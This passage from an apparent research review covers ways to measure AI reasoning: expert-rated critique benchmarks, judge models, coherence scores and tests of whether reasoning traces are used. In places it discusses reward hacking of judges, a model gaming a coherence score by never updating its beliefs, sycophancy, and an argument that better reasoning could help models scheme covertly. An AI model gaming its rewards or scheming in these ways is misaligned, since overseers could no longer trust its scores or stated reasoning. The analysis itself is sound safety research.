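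The *weighted pairwise ranking error* compares how the model and the human rater order pairs of critiques of the same position. If the orders match, the loss is zero. If the model reverses the order, the loss is the difference between the two human ratings, and if it ties the critiques, the loss is half that difference. Preferring critique A to critique B would add a full point to the loss, while swapping two critiques that the human rated 0.45 and 0.43 would add only 0.02. The final figure averages the loss over pairs within each position, and then over positions.

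The *custom weighted loss* compares the ratings themselves. With $\Delta$ for the absolute difference between the human's rating and the model's, it is

$$0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{dead weight}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{single issue}}.$$

For Opus 4 on critique A, this comes to 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73. If the human rates clarity below 0.5, only the overall and clarity ratings count, with equal weight, because the other ratings mean little when the text is incomprehensible.

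The two losses penalize different mistakes. If Opus 4 had given critique B 0.95, its ranking error on the pair would be zero, even though its rating of critique A was far too high. The high rating doesn't matter to someone choosing the better of the two, but it could do harm in training. If the other critiques in a GRPO group scored around 0.2, both A and B would get a large positive advantage, and the policy would learn to write more critiques like A.

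Mean squared error, a more familiar measure, was a poor choice because it rewards hedging. Only a few frontier models scored better by this measure than simply giving every critique the dataset's average rating, a bit over 0.3.

### How far the raters agree

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the original version and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the larger one. A model's LMCA score is therefore roughly a measure of its agreement with one researcher. Whether it measures anything more depends on how much other people agree with her.

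Three colleagues each rated between 103 and 209 of the critiques Cooper had rated. Their ratings differed from her first ratings by an average of 0.139 to 0.159 on the custom weighted loss. On the same critiques, the ratings from GPT-5, the best model tested, differed from hers by 0.204 to 0.211. The colleagues agreed with Cooper more than GPT-5 did, but not by a huge margin.

The team also ran a more careful test on 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some, at first without seeing each other's ratings. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, under instructions to change a rating only for a reason and never just because others disagreed. Their first ratings were 0.081 to 0.127 away from the group's final average, and their final ratings were 0.058 to 0.069 away. GPT-5's ratings were 0.169 away. This comparison slightly favors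 the humans, since each person's final ratings are part of the average.

Much of the early disagreement came from mistakes. Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 from the group's final average, but after she double-checked most of them, before any discussion, the distance fell to 0.077. Most of the other large gaps arose because raters read a text differently or disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs. In one case, raters disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true but still largely agreed on how strong the critique was, as the approach requires.

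Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was about a critique of a proposal that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall ratings of the critique ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters couldn't agree on how much anyone making such a proposal would already have considered that right.

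These results make it unlikely that LMCA reflects only one person's taste. But four of the six raters co-wrote the paper, and all six used the same rubric. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results, especially for critiques that appeal to intuition, where a rater's own view of the conclusion tends to affect the rating.

### How well models judge

GPT-5 had an error of 0.080 on the ranking measure, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Newer and larger models usually did better than older and smaller ones from the same company, which eased a worry that training models to be agreeable or cautious might have made them worse at judging philosophy.

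Extended thinking, the long reasoning that developers train models to write before they answer, made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without it. The thinking version had a lower error in six pairs, a higher one in three, and the same in one. No gap was larger than 0.015, while the 95% confidence intervals were about ±0.02. Their best guess is that developers train this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

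However, the prompt asked every model to think step by step, so even the "non-thinking" versions wrote out some reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that extra thinking added little in the models of 2025, but not whether reasoning itself helps. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a later test that suggests it does. Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.065 when it had to give a rating immediately and 0.050 when it could reason first.

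### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Cooper and colleagues, who work at Redwood Research and Anthropic, combine LMCA with two other benchmarks in the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA counts for 60% of the index. ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are logically consistent, counts for 20%. The remaining 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. Many of these involve a near-copy of the model or someone who can predict the model's behaviour. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, random guessing gets 40% of the questions right.

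The index runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for a perfect score on everything. Epoch AI defines its LMCA component as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100, rather than using either of the two losses above, so a model that rated every critique 0.2 too high would lose no points. Because the human ratings are noisy, the index's developers estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA. With 100 on the other two benchmarks, the ceiling for the whole index would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

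Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 73.6 (±2.1), as of 10 August 2026. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, so later models have probably passed it. DTBench will soon stop being informative, since Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of its questions correctly. If Opus 5 had full marks on DTBench, its overall score would imply a weighted average of only 67 on LMCA and ACCoRD, so most of the remaining room for improvement is there. The paper loosely predicts that LMCA will start saturating around August 2027.

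Some people don't want these scores to rise. The hope behind the index is that better conceptual reasoning will help AI systems reduce the risks from AI. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that weakness in this area is a large part of what makes current models safe, because it keeps models with somewhat bad goals from becoming schemers that pursue those goals covertly. The post williawa is responding to accepts that better conceptual reasoning would speed up scheming, but predicts that it would speed up safety work more. A benchmark can't settle this, because the dispute is over what models would do with the ability.

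### Training a judge on the ratings

If experts can rate arguments, a model can learn to imitate their ratings, and the model's ratings could then serve as a reward. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, from August 2026, describes a first step toward this with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters.

Judges on LMCA normally write out their reasoning and then give a rating, and researchers average several attempts. Training a model to do this directly would require expert-written reasoning for each critique, and LMCA has very little of that. The team instead asked Qwen for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning, and averaged the digits, weighted by the probability it gave to each. If it gives 30% to a 6 and 70% to a 7, its rating is 6.7. This method takes little compute and produces the same answer every time. It made the untrained model only slightly less accurate,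 with a ranking error of 0.108 instead of 0.100.

They then fine-tuned a small set of added weights on the expert ratings. The training target was a bell curve over the ten digits, centred on the expert's rating. A near miss therefore gets only a small penalty, and the model can't score well by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9 when the expert's rating is in the middle.

The team split the data into training and test sets in five ways. The trained judge beat the original model on all five test sets, closed about half of the gap to Opus 4.8, and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. These runs made three passes through the training data, which was too few. On one split, three passes reduced the error from 0.111 to 0.076, and twelve passes reduced it to 0.053, even though the longer run trained on 262 critiques instead of 343. Qwen evidently had much of the ability already and needed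 only a few hundred ratings to show it.

Most of the improvement came from scoring bad critiques more accurately. Among the critiques in one test set that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the original model gave 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones a score of 0.9 or higher. After training, both figures fell to zero.

To check whether the judge had only learned to distrust the style of language models, the team had the critiques reworded and also translated into Mandarin. The improvement held after rewording. In Mandarin, the trained judge did worse than the original model on two of the five splits, but training for twelve passes on one split cut the Mandarin error from 0.098 to 0.055, so short training may explain part of the problem. These checks rule out reliance on exact wording but not on cues such as length, which rewording and translation largely preserve.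 Length is a concern because the long critiques that LMCA's own authors wrote are almost always strong.

The fall from 29% to zero is encouraging for measuring arguments, but it is weaker evidence that the judge would make a safe reward. The result rests on 58 model-written critiques. If the trained judge still gave top marks to 5% of such junk critiques, a sample of 58 would miss the problem entirely about one time in twenty. At that rate, a best-of-16 search among junk critiques would find at least one with top marks more than half the time. The 58 critiques also weren't written to fool this particular judge, whereas a policy in training would in effect be searching for critiques that fool it.

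The team had not yet trained any model against the judge. They call this the natural next step and expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

### Judging for the crowd

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, report less favorable results for models as judges. They tested 12 open models on 1,271 short arguments from an online debate site. For each of 13,952 pairs, a crowd worker had chosen the better argument, or called a tie, on logic, on rhetoric and on how well it helped to resolve the disagreement. The models had to make the same judgments.

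The best of them, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, agreed with the crowd workers 53% of the time, compared with 36% for random answers and about 47% for always giving the most common answer. The paper describes the best model's agreement as moderate, citing a Cohen's kappa of 0.493. Kappa is meant to correct for chance, so random answers should score about 0. Here they score 0.286, and always giving the most common answer scores about 0.43, so 0.493 is much less impressive than it looks. If we treat the 36% agreement of random answers as chance, the usual formula gives the best model a kappa of only about 0.27.

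The rankings are more informative. Ocampo and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument $i$ a strength $\gamma_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}.$$

An argument with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in three comparisons out of four. The strengths calculated from the Llama model's answers correlated at 0.47 with those calculated from the crowd workers' answers, compared with 0.10 for always giving the most common answer. Two other models had kappas of 0.33 to 0.40, but their rankings were almost unrelated to the crowd's. They tended to pick whichever argument came second, and the crowd picked that argument about 40% of the time.

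The correlation of 0.47 is hard to interpret. Only one crowd worker judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two would have agreed. The models are also older than those at the top of the LMCA rankings. The low correlation could come from weak model judges, careless crowd workers, or both. In LMCA, several people rated some of the same critiques, which makes it possible to estimate how well an ideal judge would do.

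### Agreement and validity

A judge can agree with experts for the wrong reasons. In LMCA, model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, so a judge could do well by recognizing which critiques came from models. As an invented example, suppose half of the critiques came from models and had an average rating of 0.15, the other half came from people and averaged 0.45, and the standard deviation of all the ratings was 0.35. A judge that only distinguished models from people would have a correlation with the experts of 0.43 (half the gap between the averages, 0.15, divided by 0.35), about half the estimated ceiling of 0.85. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could do well on their dataset in such meaningless ways. Their raters didn't see who had written a critique, though they could often tell.

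Testing only on human-written critiques removes this shortcut. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) does this, using 763 critiques of 287 positions to check the judgement of models trained for a different purpose. The ratings are not used in training, so they can serve as a gold score.

Agreement between judge models is even weaker evidence. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) had models defend their own arguments about dilemmas, used two other models to score the defences, and treated high agreement between the two judges as a sign that the scores reflect something in the defences themselves. Agreement makes it less likely that the scores come from a quirk of one judge, but two models can share a bias. In the study by Ocampo and colleagues, the rankings of a large Qwen model had a correlation of 0.83 with those of the best Llama model, while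 neither had a correlation above 0.48 with the human rankings. Noise in the human answers could explain much of that difference, but the models may also have shared preferences that the crowd workers lacked, which adding more models to the panel would not reveal.

### Judging arguments and producing them

The Conceptual Reasoning Index measures how well models judge arguments, but not yet how well they produce them. Many people can recognize a strong objection that they wouldn't have thought of, and the same may be true of models. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to compare the two abilities. A model writes something to meet a criterion and then, in a separate call, judges whether its own text meets it. If the model judges that it doesn't, it is applying the criterion differently when writing and when judging. A model can also pass this test by misapplying the criterion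 the same way both times. For example, Opus 4 could have written critique A itself and then given it 0.9.

LMCA can also test how well a model writes critiques. The model writes a new critique of a position that already has, say, three rated critiques, and a second model rates the new one after seeing the rubric and those three examples. Cooper and colleagues report that these ratings are fairly accurate, and they hope to add such a test to the index.

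Training would test those ratings much more severely. *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, a note on training models to debate, raises the concern that on questions that are hard to verify, models will become compelling faster than they become accurate. To find out whether that happens with conceptual arguments, someone could train a policy against the Qwen judge and, at intervals, have experts rate the policy's critiques without seeing the judge's scores. At 5 to 15 minutes per rating, 200 critiques at each of five checkpoints would take one expert about 80 to 250 hours.

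## Statistical tests: whether a model's beliefs are coherent

Experts rate arguments slowly and often disagree, but some mistakes can be found without them. If a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing, at least one number is wrong, and nobody has to know anything about the bill to see that. Several reasoning scores use this idea to test whether a model's beliefs are *coherent*, meaning that they fit together as a rational agent's would. These scores need no answer key, so they seem most useful for questions that don't have one.

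### Why rational changes of mind are unpredictable

Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of passing. A committee votes on it tomorrow, and she thinks approval and rejection are equally likely. If the committee approves the bill, she will raise her estimate to 90%; if it rejects the bill, she will lower it to 30%. Her expected estimate tomorrow is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as her estimate today.

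This has to be true of any rational reasoner. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$ that could turn out in several ways $e$,

$$\mathbb{E}[P(H \mid E)] = \sum_e P(e)\,P(H \mid e) = \sum_e P(H, e) = P(H).$$

If she expected to be at 70% tomorrow, she would already have a reason to be at 70% today. Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale when its expected next value always equals its present one, so this is the *martingale property* of beliefs. The expected value is an average, so a belief can still be more likely to move one way than the other. For example, someone who is 99% sure that a plane will land safely will probably become slightly surer, but the small chance of a large drop in confidence balances this out.

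He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a reasoning score. For each question they take a model's probability before it reasons, $b_{\text{prior}}$, and the change after reasoning, $\Delta b$. They then fit a straight line through all the questions:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon.$$

The *Martingale Score* is the slope $\beta_1$. If beliefs have the martingale property, the slope should be zero, apart from sampling noise. Suppose that beliefs starting at 0.8 end at 0.86 on average, and those starting at 0.2 end at 0.14. The changes are +0.06 and −0.06, so the slope is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2. The model tends to become surer of its first view, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. A negative slope would mean that it tends to back away from that view.

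A model can have a slope of zero and still be irrational. For example, if every belief rises by 0.1, the changes are perfectly predictable but the slope is still zero.

A positive slope also doesn't prove that a model is stubborn. The derivation uses the reasoner's own probabilities, while the score uses what happens over many real questions. A model might start at 60% on answers that are right 90% of the time, reason carefully, and end at 90%. Its changes of mind would be predictable and its slope steeply positive, even though the reasoning had corrected first guesses that were too low. To tell this apart from entrenchment, we need to know whether the model became more accurate.

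### How six models did

He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Llama 4. The models answered forecasting questions from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket, value-laden questions from r/ChangeMyView (a forum where people invite arguments against their views), and questions about whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated copies of themselves. GPT-4o read each trace and assigned a probability after every step.

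With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. The average was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for value questions. He and colleagues report 0.086 for paper review, but that average seems to count three negative scores as positive. With the correct signs, it is about 0.057. Each score is a slope per step, so the effect can build up. At a constant 0.103, two beliefs that start 0.2 apart, at 0.4 and 0.6, would be about 0.33 apart after five steps.

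In debates about forecasts, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero. In debates about paper review, all 18 were positive and averaged about 0.14.

One check was a prompt instructing models to argue only for what they already believed. If the score measures entrenchment, this prompt should raise it. In forecasting, it doubled the average score for step-by-step reasoning, from 0.031 with no prompt to 0.062. But in paper review, it pushed the scores of three of the six models below zero.

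The check against accuracy was also more convincing for forecasting. He and colleagues used the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. In step-by-step forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one worse than 0.25. They describe the link as causal, but a correlation across models and prompts can't establish that. They concede that they did not show the correlation for paper review, and suggest that noisy acceptance decisions are the reason. The value questions have no outcomes to check against. The evidence that the score tracks accuracy therefore comes from forecasting, where we can measure accuracy directly once the outcomes are known.

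It is also unclear whose beliefs the Martingale Score describes. GPT-4o was instructed to give its own probability, as an independent observer, after each step of the other model's reasoning, so the score partly measures how that reasoning sways GPT-4o. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human evaluators, on fewer than 200 ratings each, so the reasoning might sway a human reader similarly. But the ratings still don't measure what the reasoning model believed.

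### The model that never changes its mind

He et al. suggest that developers could use the Martingale Score as a training objective. However, a model that never changes its mind would get a perfect score, because every $\Delta b$, and therefore the slope, would be zero.

Training could easily find this solution, because every step towards it increases the reward. A model that halves all its updates halves its score without weighing the evidence any better. It could also make small random changes to its probabilities, since those are unpredictable too.

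Something like this may already affect the comparison between debate and step-by-step reasoning. He et al. conclude from a regression that debate reduces entrenchment, but they also report that models make much smaller updates in debates. Some of the improvement may just reflect these smaller updates.

The paper by He and colleagues opens with the example of a stubborn person who refuses to be shown wrong. They don't discuss the fact that this person would have a perfect Martingale Score. They do propose training a model on the Martingale Score and checking whether its Brier score also improves. This would expose a model that never updates, since its forecasts can't improve through reasoning. But this check needs known outcomes, and the main attraction of the Martingale Score is that it doesn't need them.

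A rational reasoner who meets no new evidence keeps the same beliefs. So a model that never changes its mind will pass any test of belief changes that rational reasoners always pass, whatever formula the test uses. To detect such a model, we need some evidence that there was something to learn.

### Answers that predict one another

Another kind of coherence concerns many answers at once. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, measure *mutual predictability*, which is how well a model can guess each answer from all the others. For questions $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ such as "true" or "false", it is

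$$\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled questions}).$$

The algorithm starts with a few random labels, typically eight. Without access to the correct labels, it then adds and revises labels one at a time, mostly keeping the changes that raise this sum.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the algorithm's labels, and on two tasks these models were almost as accurate as models fine-tuned on true labels. On judging solutions to school mathematics problems, accuracy was 77.0% with the algorithm's labels and 78.1% with true labels. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it was 90.9% and 92.0%. On choosing the better of two chatbot answers, accuracy was 68.0% with the algorithm's labels and 65.5% with labels from crowd workers.

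They also used such labels to train a reward model, then used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels. A reward model built on Claude 4 Opus graded it better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The assistant was not rewarded for mutual predictability itself, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model can raise its reward by writing whatever makes its answers predictable.

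The search sometimes gave every example the same label, such as "true", because each label is then very easy to predict from the rest. Wen and colleagues prevented this with simple logical rules, such as that answer A can't be better than B while B is better than A. Without these rules, the labels for the chatbot comparisons almost always collapsed into a single value, though this was rare on TruthfulQA.

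Logical consistency doesn't determine the correct labels either. For example, the claims to label might be that honesty is more harmless than lying, that lying is more harmless than honesty, and a similar pair about writing correct code and hacking tests. Marking the two sensible claims true and the two absurd ones false is consistent, but so is the reverse. The algorithm chooses the sensible labels because the pretrained model has learned from human text what "harmless" means. When Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun, the algorithm did no better than chance, because nothing in pretraining connects good poems with the sun.

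Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theory of why such methods work. They define coherence as the log probability of all the answers taken together, and study using it to choose among sets of answers when only a few true labels are available. They prove that choosing by coherence gives the best worst-case guarantee when the model's initial probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. A pretrained model's probabilities are usually the closest available, so most of the accuracy comes from what the model learned in pretraining, and the search for coherence elicits it.

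A model with a bad starting point would become coherent but still be wrong. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from Anthropic's AI safety fellows programme, gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot in 1543 trained on vast amounts of church text. Its most mutually predictable answers would presumably put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

Real models show a milder version of this problem. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods that use few or no labels, including one related to the algorithm above that needs less compute. They gave Llama 3.1 8B statements by politicians and other public figures that varied in both accuracy and political leaning. When they asked which statements were accurate, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched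 political leaning better than accuracy. Sorting statements by party is coherent, but it doesn't identify the accurate ones. The researchers suspect that politics was the more prominent pattern to the model.

They also mixed mathematics solutions with political value statements that have no objectively right answer. A good method should have given confident predictions for the mathematics and uncertain ones for the politics. All the label-free methods gave about equally confident predictions for both. This matters for reasoning scores because philosophical and strategic questions are much more like the value statements than the mathematics.

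### Penalties for irrational beliefs and choices

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes a more systematic approach based on theorems from economics. Each theorem provides tests that a set of answers passes if and only if some rational agent could have given those answers. Answers that pass would therefore also pass any other test of the same kind of rationality.

For probabilities, the test is whether someone could make bets that guarantee the model a loss. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. By its own numbers, it should pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. It pays $1.20 and gets back exactly $1. Andrews uses the largest guaranteed loss per dollar of total stakes as the penalty:

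$$L(p) = \max_{b}\ \min_{\omega}\ \sum_i b_i\,\big(1_{E_i}(\omega) - p(E_i)\big), \qquad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1.$$

Here $p(E_i)$ is the model's probability for event $E_i$, $b_i$ is the opponent's stake on it (negative for a bet against), and $1_{E_i}(\omega)$ is 1 if the event happens in outcome $\omega$ and 0 if not. In the rain example, $L(p)$ is 0.1. $L(p)$ is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent, and we can calculate it by computer without knowing whether it rained.

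We can test a model's choices in a similar way. Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, and a model spends $7 on one apple and three loaves when it could have bought three apples and one loaf for $5. Later the prices swap, and it spends $7 on three apples and one loaf when its earlier basket would have cost $5. Each time, it rejected a cheaper basket that it chose on the other occasion. If the model prefers more to less, no fixed preferences can explain both choices. The penalty measures how much we would have to shrink the model's budgets to remove the contradiction, which is about 29% here. Andrews adds a third test for whether a single set of beliefs and preferences could explain a model's investments under uncertainty.

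A model can also easily satisfy these penalties without good judgement. A model that is certain the moon is made of cheese can be coherent if it accepts everything that follows. A shopper who spends every cent on bread at any price will always choose consistently. Andrews writes that "Coherence is not enough," and he intends the penalties for measurement and as an addition to other training signals, never as the only objective. The paper is a proposal and includes no training experiments of its own.

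### Fine-tuning for coherence

In *From Drift to Coherence* (ICML 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues did train on a form of coherence. They asked models to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in view. Repeating an answer brings no new information about the world, so the average probabilities shouldn't drift. With Llama 3.1 8B, they drifted for about the first five answers and then settled.

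They fine-tuned models to give the settled probabilities from the start. If $p^{(k)}$ is the model's average prediction for its $k$-th next answer, the training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{k_1 < k_2}\big[H\big(p^{(k_2)},\, p^{(k_1)}\big)\big],$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the earlier prediction matches the later one. Training adjusts only the earlier prediction and treats the later one as a fixed target.

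The drift fell sharply, and accuracy barely changed. The table compares the original Llama model with the fine-tuned one when its prompt included one or five sample answers. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so lower is better.

| Test | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, fine-tuned (1 / 5 samples) | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, fine-tuned (1 / 5 samples) |
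|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyMMLU | 61.2% | 62.3% / 62.2% | 0.246 | 0.123 / 0.157 |
| AI2-ARC | 80.5% | 81.5% / 80.5% | 0.125 | 0.194 / 0.085 |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.0% | 78.0% / 77.0% | 0.107 | 0.114 / 0.067 |

Calibration improved in four of the six comparisons and got worse in two. A lay summary of *From Drift to Coherence* on the conference's website overstates this result by saying that the method "drastically" improves calibration. In the paper itself, Kim and colleagues point out that their method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are correct, and that coherence is necessary for good probabilities but does not guarantee them.

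The experiment shows that training for coherence need not ruin a model, but the training pressure was mild. The target was the model's own settled answer, so the model had little to gain from finding a new way to be consistent. The training also taught the model to keep its beliefs unchanged when there was nothing to learn, which is much easier than changing them by the right amount when there is.

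### Seven ways of not seeking the truth

In their study, the fellows tried to cover more of what makes reasoning good. They defined truth-seeking as a model's ability to use reasoning to challenge the beliefs it absorbed in training. Nobody knows how to measure this directly, so they listed seven ways to fail at it and looked for a measure of each.

| Failure | What it looks like | Measure |
|---|---|---|
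| Concealing conceptual confusion | Long technical detail around a gaping hole | Debate-based judge model |
| Over-optimising for acceptability | Leaving out a relevant fact that might offend | Debate-based judge model |
| Parroting common wisdom | Applying familiar ideas that hardly fit the problem | Debate-based judge model |
| Confirmation bias | Drifting towards the initial view | Martingale Score |
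| Latent sycophancy | Reasoning worse once the user has stated an opinion | Loss of accuracy when the user backs a false answer |
| Inconsistent beliefs | Answers that don't fit together | Mutual predictability |
| Lack of predictive power | Claims too vague to be wrong | Whether the response helps another model predict web search results |

The study found potentially useful measures for all seven except predictive power. Different predictor models barely agreed on which responses were helpful, and the resulting score did not correlate with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

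The debate-based judge was the best of about a dozen designs. After calibration on three human-labelled examples, its scores had a correlation of 0.595 with human labels on a set of difficult conceptual questions. For comparison, He and colleagues give a correlation of 0.58 between two panels of reviewers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The post gives this figure as "5.8", which must be a misprint, since a correlation can't be above 1. In 2021 the conference had two independent committees review 10% of its submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that they disagreed about whether to accept 23% of these papers.

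The judge agreed with human labels about as well as two committees agreed with each other about papers. This is encouraging, but the tasks are different, and the judge was the best of a dozen designs, so some of its lead is probably luck. The post also says it is unclear whether the correlation would hold up after training against the judge.

The measure of latent sycophancy used questions with two answers, one of them false but easier to justify. When the user backed the false answer without giving a reason, models became less accurate, and their traces were less likely to include the subtler considerations for the other answer.

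The study extended mutual predictability from yes-or-no labels to free text and found that it correlated strongly with LMArena ratings. The length and style of responses did not explain the correlation. Larger pretrained models judged mutual predictability better than smaller ones, but larger chat models judged it worse. The post suggests that pretraining optimizes for truth and chat training for what people like. But LMArena ratings also measure what people like, so they are an odd standard for truth-seeking.

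The study then trained models on one measure and tested them on others. In about half of these tests, the training either didn't help or made the other measure worse, and in none of them did forecasts become more accurate. Only two combinations transferred well. Training for consistency reduced conceptual confusion on conceptual questions, and training for accuracy made beliefs more consistent in forecasting. Andrews cites separate work in which training on real outcomes also made forecasts more coherent, although the training didn't reward coherence. In forecasting at least, training for accuracy seems to improve coherence more readily than training for coherence improves accuracy.

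### Rewarding coverage and rewarding accuracy

Two kinds of reinforcement learning had clearer benefits. *Reasoning-coverage training* uses questions that have no answer key but that people have discussed in writing. The reward is the share of the human writer's considerations that the model also mentions. It doesn't penalize the model for adding points the human missed or for reaching a different conclusion, so the model can learn from mediocre writers without copying their judgement.

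The training questions came from r/ChangeMyView, books and highly cited research papers. The reward rose a lot, and the trained model also did much better on other subjects and measures. According to follow-up analysis, these gains came from the model learning to use much longer traces. The model also began to write forecasting reports with explicit probabilities, without being rewarded for it. It got better at thinking of considerations, but not obviously at weighing them.

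That fits the reward, which, like the product of centrality and strength in LMCA, doesn't penalize bad points. Some of the gains on other measures could also come from judge models scoring long answers higher. In a fair test, experts would rate the trained model's conclusions without seeing how many considerations it had listed.

The other method used the Brier score as the reward for forecasts. If an event happens a fraction $q$ of the time and the model says $p$, its expected Brier score is

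$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term doesn't depend on the model's answer, so the expected score is best when $p = q$. For an event with a 70% chance, the expected score is 0.21 if the model answers 70% and 0.30 if it answers 100%. A reward for being on the right side of 50% would be the same for both answers.

Brier training improved forecasts more than fine-tuning on examples or putting examples in the prompt did. It made the model's probabilities match real frequencies more closely and made the model better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Fine-tuning on examples also made the model better at telling these events apart, but it made calibration worse. Brier training carried over to one other measure, making the model less prone to over-optimise for acceptability.

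Strictly speaking, this is an outcome reward, because it depends only on the final probability and what happened, not on the contents of the model's trace. That makes it hard to game, but someone has to know the outcome to compute it.

In the study, training a model for coverage first and then on Brier scores worked poorly, even though the two methods look complementary. Coverage training teaches a model to think of considerations, and Brier training teaches it to turn them into a judgement. The post concludes that developers should choose one method or the other, depending on what the model is for. That goes further than the result supports, because training in the opposite order or on both rewards at once might work better.

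### Is there a single quality to score?

The post takes the failure to transfer as a sign that truth-seeking consists of several different abilities, and that developers therefore need several measures. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. If training on a measure mainly teaches a model to exploit its flaws, as a model can exploit the Martingale Score by never updating, then no underlying ability has improved and there is nothing to transfer. Some of the measures may also be too noisy to detect a modest improvement.

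Even if the failure to transfer is real, the abilities could still be correlated across models. People with large vocabularies tend to do well on other mental tests, but someone who memorises a dictionary will improve only on the vocabulary test. Similarly, a single reasoning score might rank models sensibly and still be a bad training target. The fellows' results are mostly evidence against training on such a score, because that would require a gain on one measure to bring gains on the others.

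A portfolio doesn't avoid this problem if developers average its scores into one reward. Suppose a model gains 0.3 on consistency by refusing to change its mind and loses 0.1 on accuracy. The average goes up by 0.1, so training pushes the model further in that direction.

Poor transfer also makes a measure held out of training less useful as a check on the others. A fall in the held-out measure is a warning. But if it stays flat while the training score rises, the model may have learned to game the training score, or it may have really improved at something the held-out measure doesn't cover.

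## Intervention tests: whether the written reasoning is used and can be followed

Even a flawless reasoning trace may have played no part in the model's answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term *post-hoc reasoning* for cases where the answer is fixed before the trace begins. We usually can't identify these cases by reading the trace, because it looks the same whether or not the model used it. So researchers run intervention tests, in which they cut the trace short, put mistakes in it, shuffle it or hand it to another model, and see what happens to the answer.

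### Cutting the trace short

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, by a team at Stanford, turns the first of these interventions into a score called *Causal Importance of Reasoning*, or CIR. Take a trace of $T$ tokens that ends in some answer. Cut it after token $k$, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives the same answer as before. Then compare each $p_k$ with $p_T$, the probability after the full trace, and average:

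$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k,\, p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, "the same answer" and "a different answer". If $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the uncertainty of such a distribution, then

$$\text{JS}(p_k, p_T) = H\!\left(\frac{p_k + p_T}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_k) + H(p_T)}{2}.$$

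With logarithms to base 2, this is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose we cut three invented traces at each quarter of their length:

| Trace | $p$ at 25% | $p$ at 50% | $p$ at 75% | $p$ at 100% | CIR |
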